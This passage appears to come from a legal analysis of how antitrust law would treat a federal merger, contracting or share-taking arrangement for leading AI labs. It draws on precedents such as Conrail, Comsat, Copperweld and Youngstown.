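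The 1970 act gave antitrust relief to companies that contracted with Amtrak to share tracks, equipment or other facilities, but only as far as they needed it to make and carry out those contracts. A similar clause for the labs could cover the chips and data centers they shared with a federal project but not the prices they charged hospitals.

Amtrak's statute, like Comsat's, declared that the corporation was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment still bound Amtrak, because the government had created it and controlled its board. But the Court accepted that the declaration was enough to deny Amtrak the government's immunity from suit. If Congress wanted an AI corporation to be outside the antitrust laws, it should leave such a declaration out of the corporation's statute.

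Conrail is the closest of the three to variant 1. By the early 1970s, Penn Central and several other railroads in the Northeast were bankrupt. Congress's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973* set up a federal planning body, the United States Railway Association, to prepare a "final system plan" for their lines. Conrail took over most of those lines in April 1976, with substantial federal funding.

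The antitrust section of the Conrail law, *Relationship to other laws* in the U.S. Code, grants no immunity from federal or state antitrust law except for actions taken to draw up the plan or carry it out as written. The
combination was exempt, but Conrail had to obey the antitrust laws when it ran its trains. Congress could use nearly the same wording for A, B and C, but the exemption would be harder to justify than it was for Conrail, many of whose lines would otherwise have closed.

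In 1985 the Transportation Department wanted to sell Conrail to Norfolk Southern, a competing railroad, but the Justice Department found that this would harm competition unless the companies gave up some lines. Congress instead had the government sell its Conrail shares to the public in 1987. A public sale of the combined AI lab would avoid giving a rival control of it, but would also create a privately owned near-monopoly. Before it buys the labs, the government should probably decide whether it would split them up again when it sold them.

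### Private contractors under federal direction

The government could also own the data centers and pay a private company to run them, as it does at most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The company would be a "person" subject to the antitrust laws, but courts have sometimes protected contractors from liability for following federal instructions.

Comsat won protection of this kind despite its statute. PanAmSat, which operated the first private international communications satellite, accused it of working with foreign partners to boycott and delay competing systems. Comsat sold satellite service as a carrier, and it also represented the United States in Intelsat, the international body that ran the global network. In that second role it took instructions from the State Department.

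In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that Comsat was immune when it acted as the American representative to Intelsat. The court relied partly on an agreement between the United States and Intelsat that gave representatives immunity. It also reasoned that Congress could not have meant Comsat to follow official directions "at its own antitrust peril". Comsat had no such protection as a carrier, and the court let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint to focus on Comsat's carrier business.

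The same court went further in *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000). Network Solutions registered internet addresses under a contract with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. When another company asked Network Solutions to add new endings to compete with ".com", the agency told Network Solutions not to. The court held that Network Solutions was immune because its contract and the government's policy required the refusal, but it declined to give all federal contractors immunity.

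The appeals court in Washington had been more skeptical a year earlier, in another case against the same company. It doubted that contractors should share the government's immunity if they could have done the job without harming competition. This seems the better rule for a combined lab. If a department ordered the lab to reserve half its chips for military work, a hospital should not be able to win damages for the resulting shortage. But if the lab then raised the hospital's price on its own, the order would not excuse the increase. Like the tax-software companies in *Byers*, the lab would want every restriction written into its federal contract.

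None of this would make the original merger lawful. A contractor's protection covers work it does for the government, but A, B and C would have to combine before the new company could sign the contract. They could avoid that problem if the agency bought their assets and hired a contractor with no competing lab.

### Federal shares in AI companies

The proposals the Trump administration discussed in 2026 involved much less federal control than government ownership of a combined lab would. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes reports that White House officials had been talking to Sam Altman for more than a year about OpenAI donating shares to the government. The shares would go into a fund that gave Americans part of AI companies' profits, perhaps through payments to households. Officials had not settled the details.

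Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, Trump endorsed similar reasoning, saying of the public and the companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

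The government has been taking stakes in companies in other industries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant about $2 billion to nine companies working on quantum computing in return for shares, including a reported 1 percent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

A minority government stake gives a company no immunity. In *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia* (1824), decided after the state of Georgia had bought shares in a bank, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. If the United States owned 5 percent of each of Labs A, B and C, a merger between them would still be presumptively illegal, and customers could still sue.

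Shared ownership could itself weaken competition, because an investor with 5 percent of every lab has less reason to want a price war between them. If federal officials passed one lab's plans to another or helped them agree on prices, the labs would be liable even if the officials were not.

A 50 percent stake is harder to assess. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot illegally conspire with each other, because they are one business. A lab could argue that the same is true of companies under common federal control. That argument would be hopeless if the government owned only 5 percent of each company. Even at 50 percent, a court might well reject it, because private investors would own the other half of each company and each board would owe duties to its own investors.

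### If Lab C refuses to sell

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle for a president who wanted to take Lab C first and resolve the legal questions later. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to begin. The mills' managers would stay on and work for the government.

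The steel companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6–3. No statute authorized the seizure, and the president's role as commander in chief did not extend to taking over private factories at home. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided not to. Justice Robert Jackson, who had written the 1941 clearance letters as attorney general, agreed with the majority. He wrote in an influential separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

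The government's case for seizing Lab C would be no stronger. Congress has let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse, and a court would probably treat the lapse as deliberate.

An older law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, comes closer. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. But the government can run the plant only to produce what it ordered, and must pay for its use. Access to an AI model probably does not count as "articles or materials" under that law, and the law would not let the president give C's models to A and B permanently. The president would need a new statute to do that, and the government would owe C's owners compensation.

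The agency could still buy A and B, and C could not use section 7 to stop it. C would then compete with a lab that could use public money to sell below cost for years. Sea-Land made much the same complaint about the Alaska Railroad. C could sue A and B over any illegal agreement they had made before the sale, but it would have to go to Congress for relief from the agency itself.
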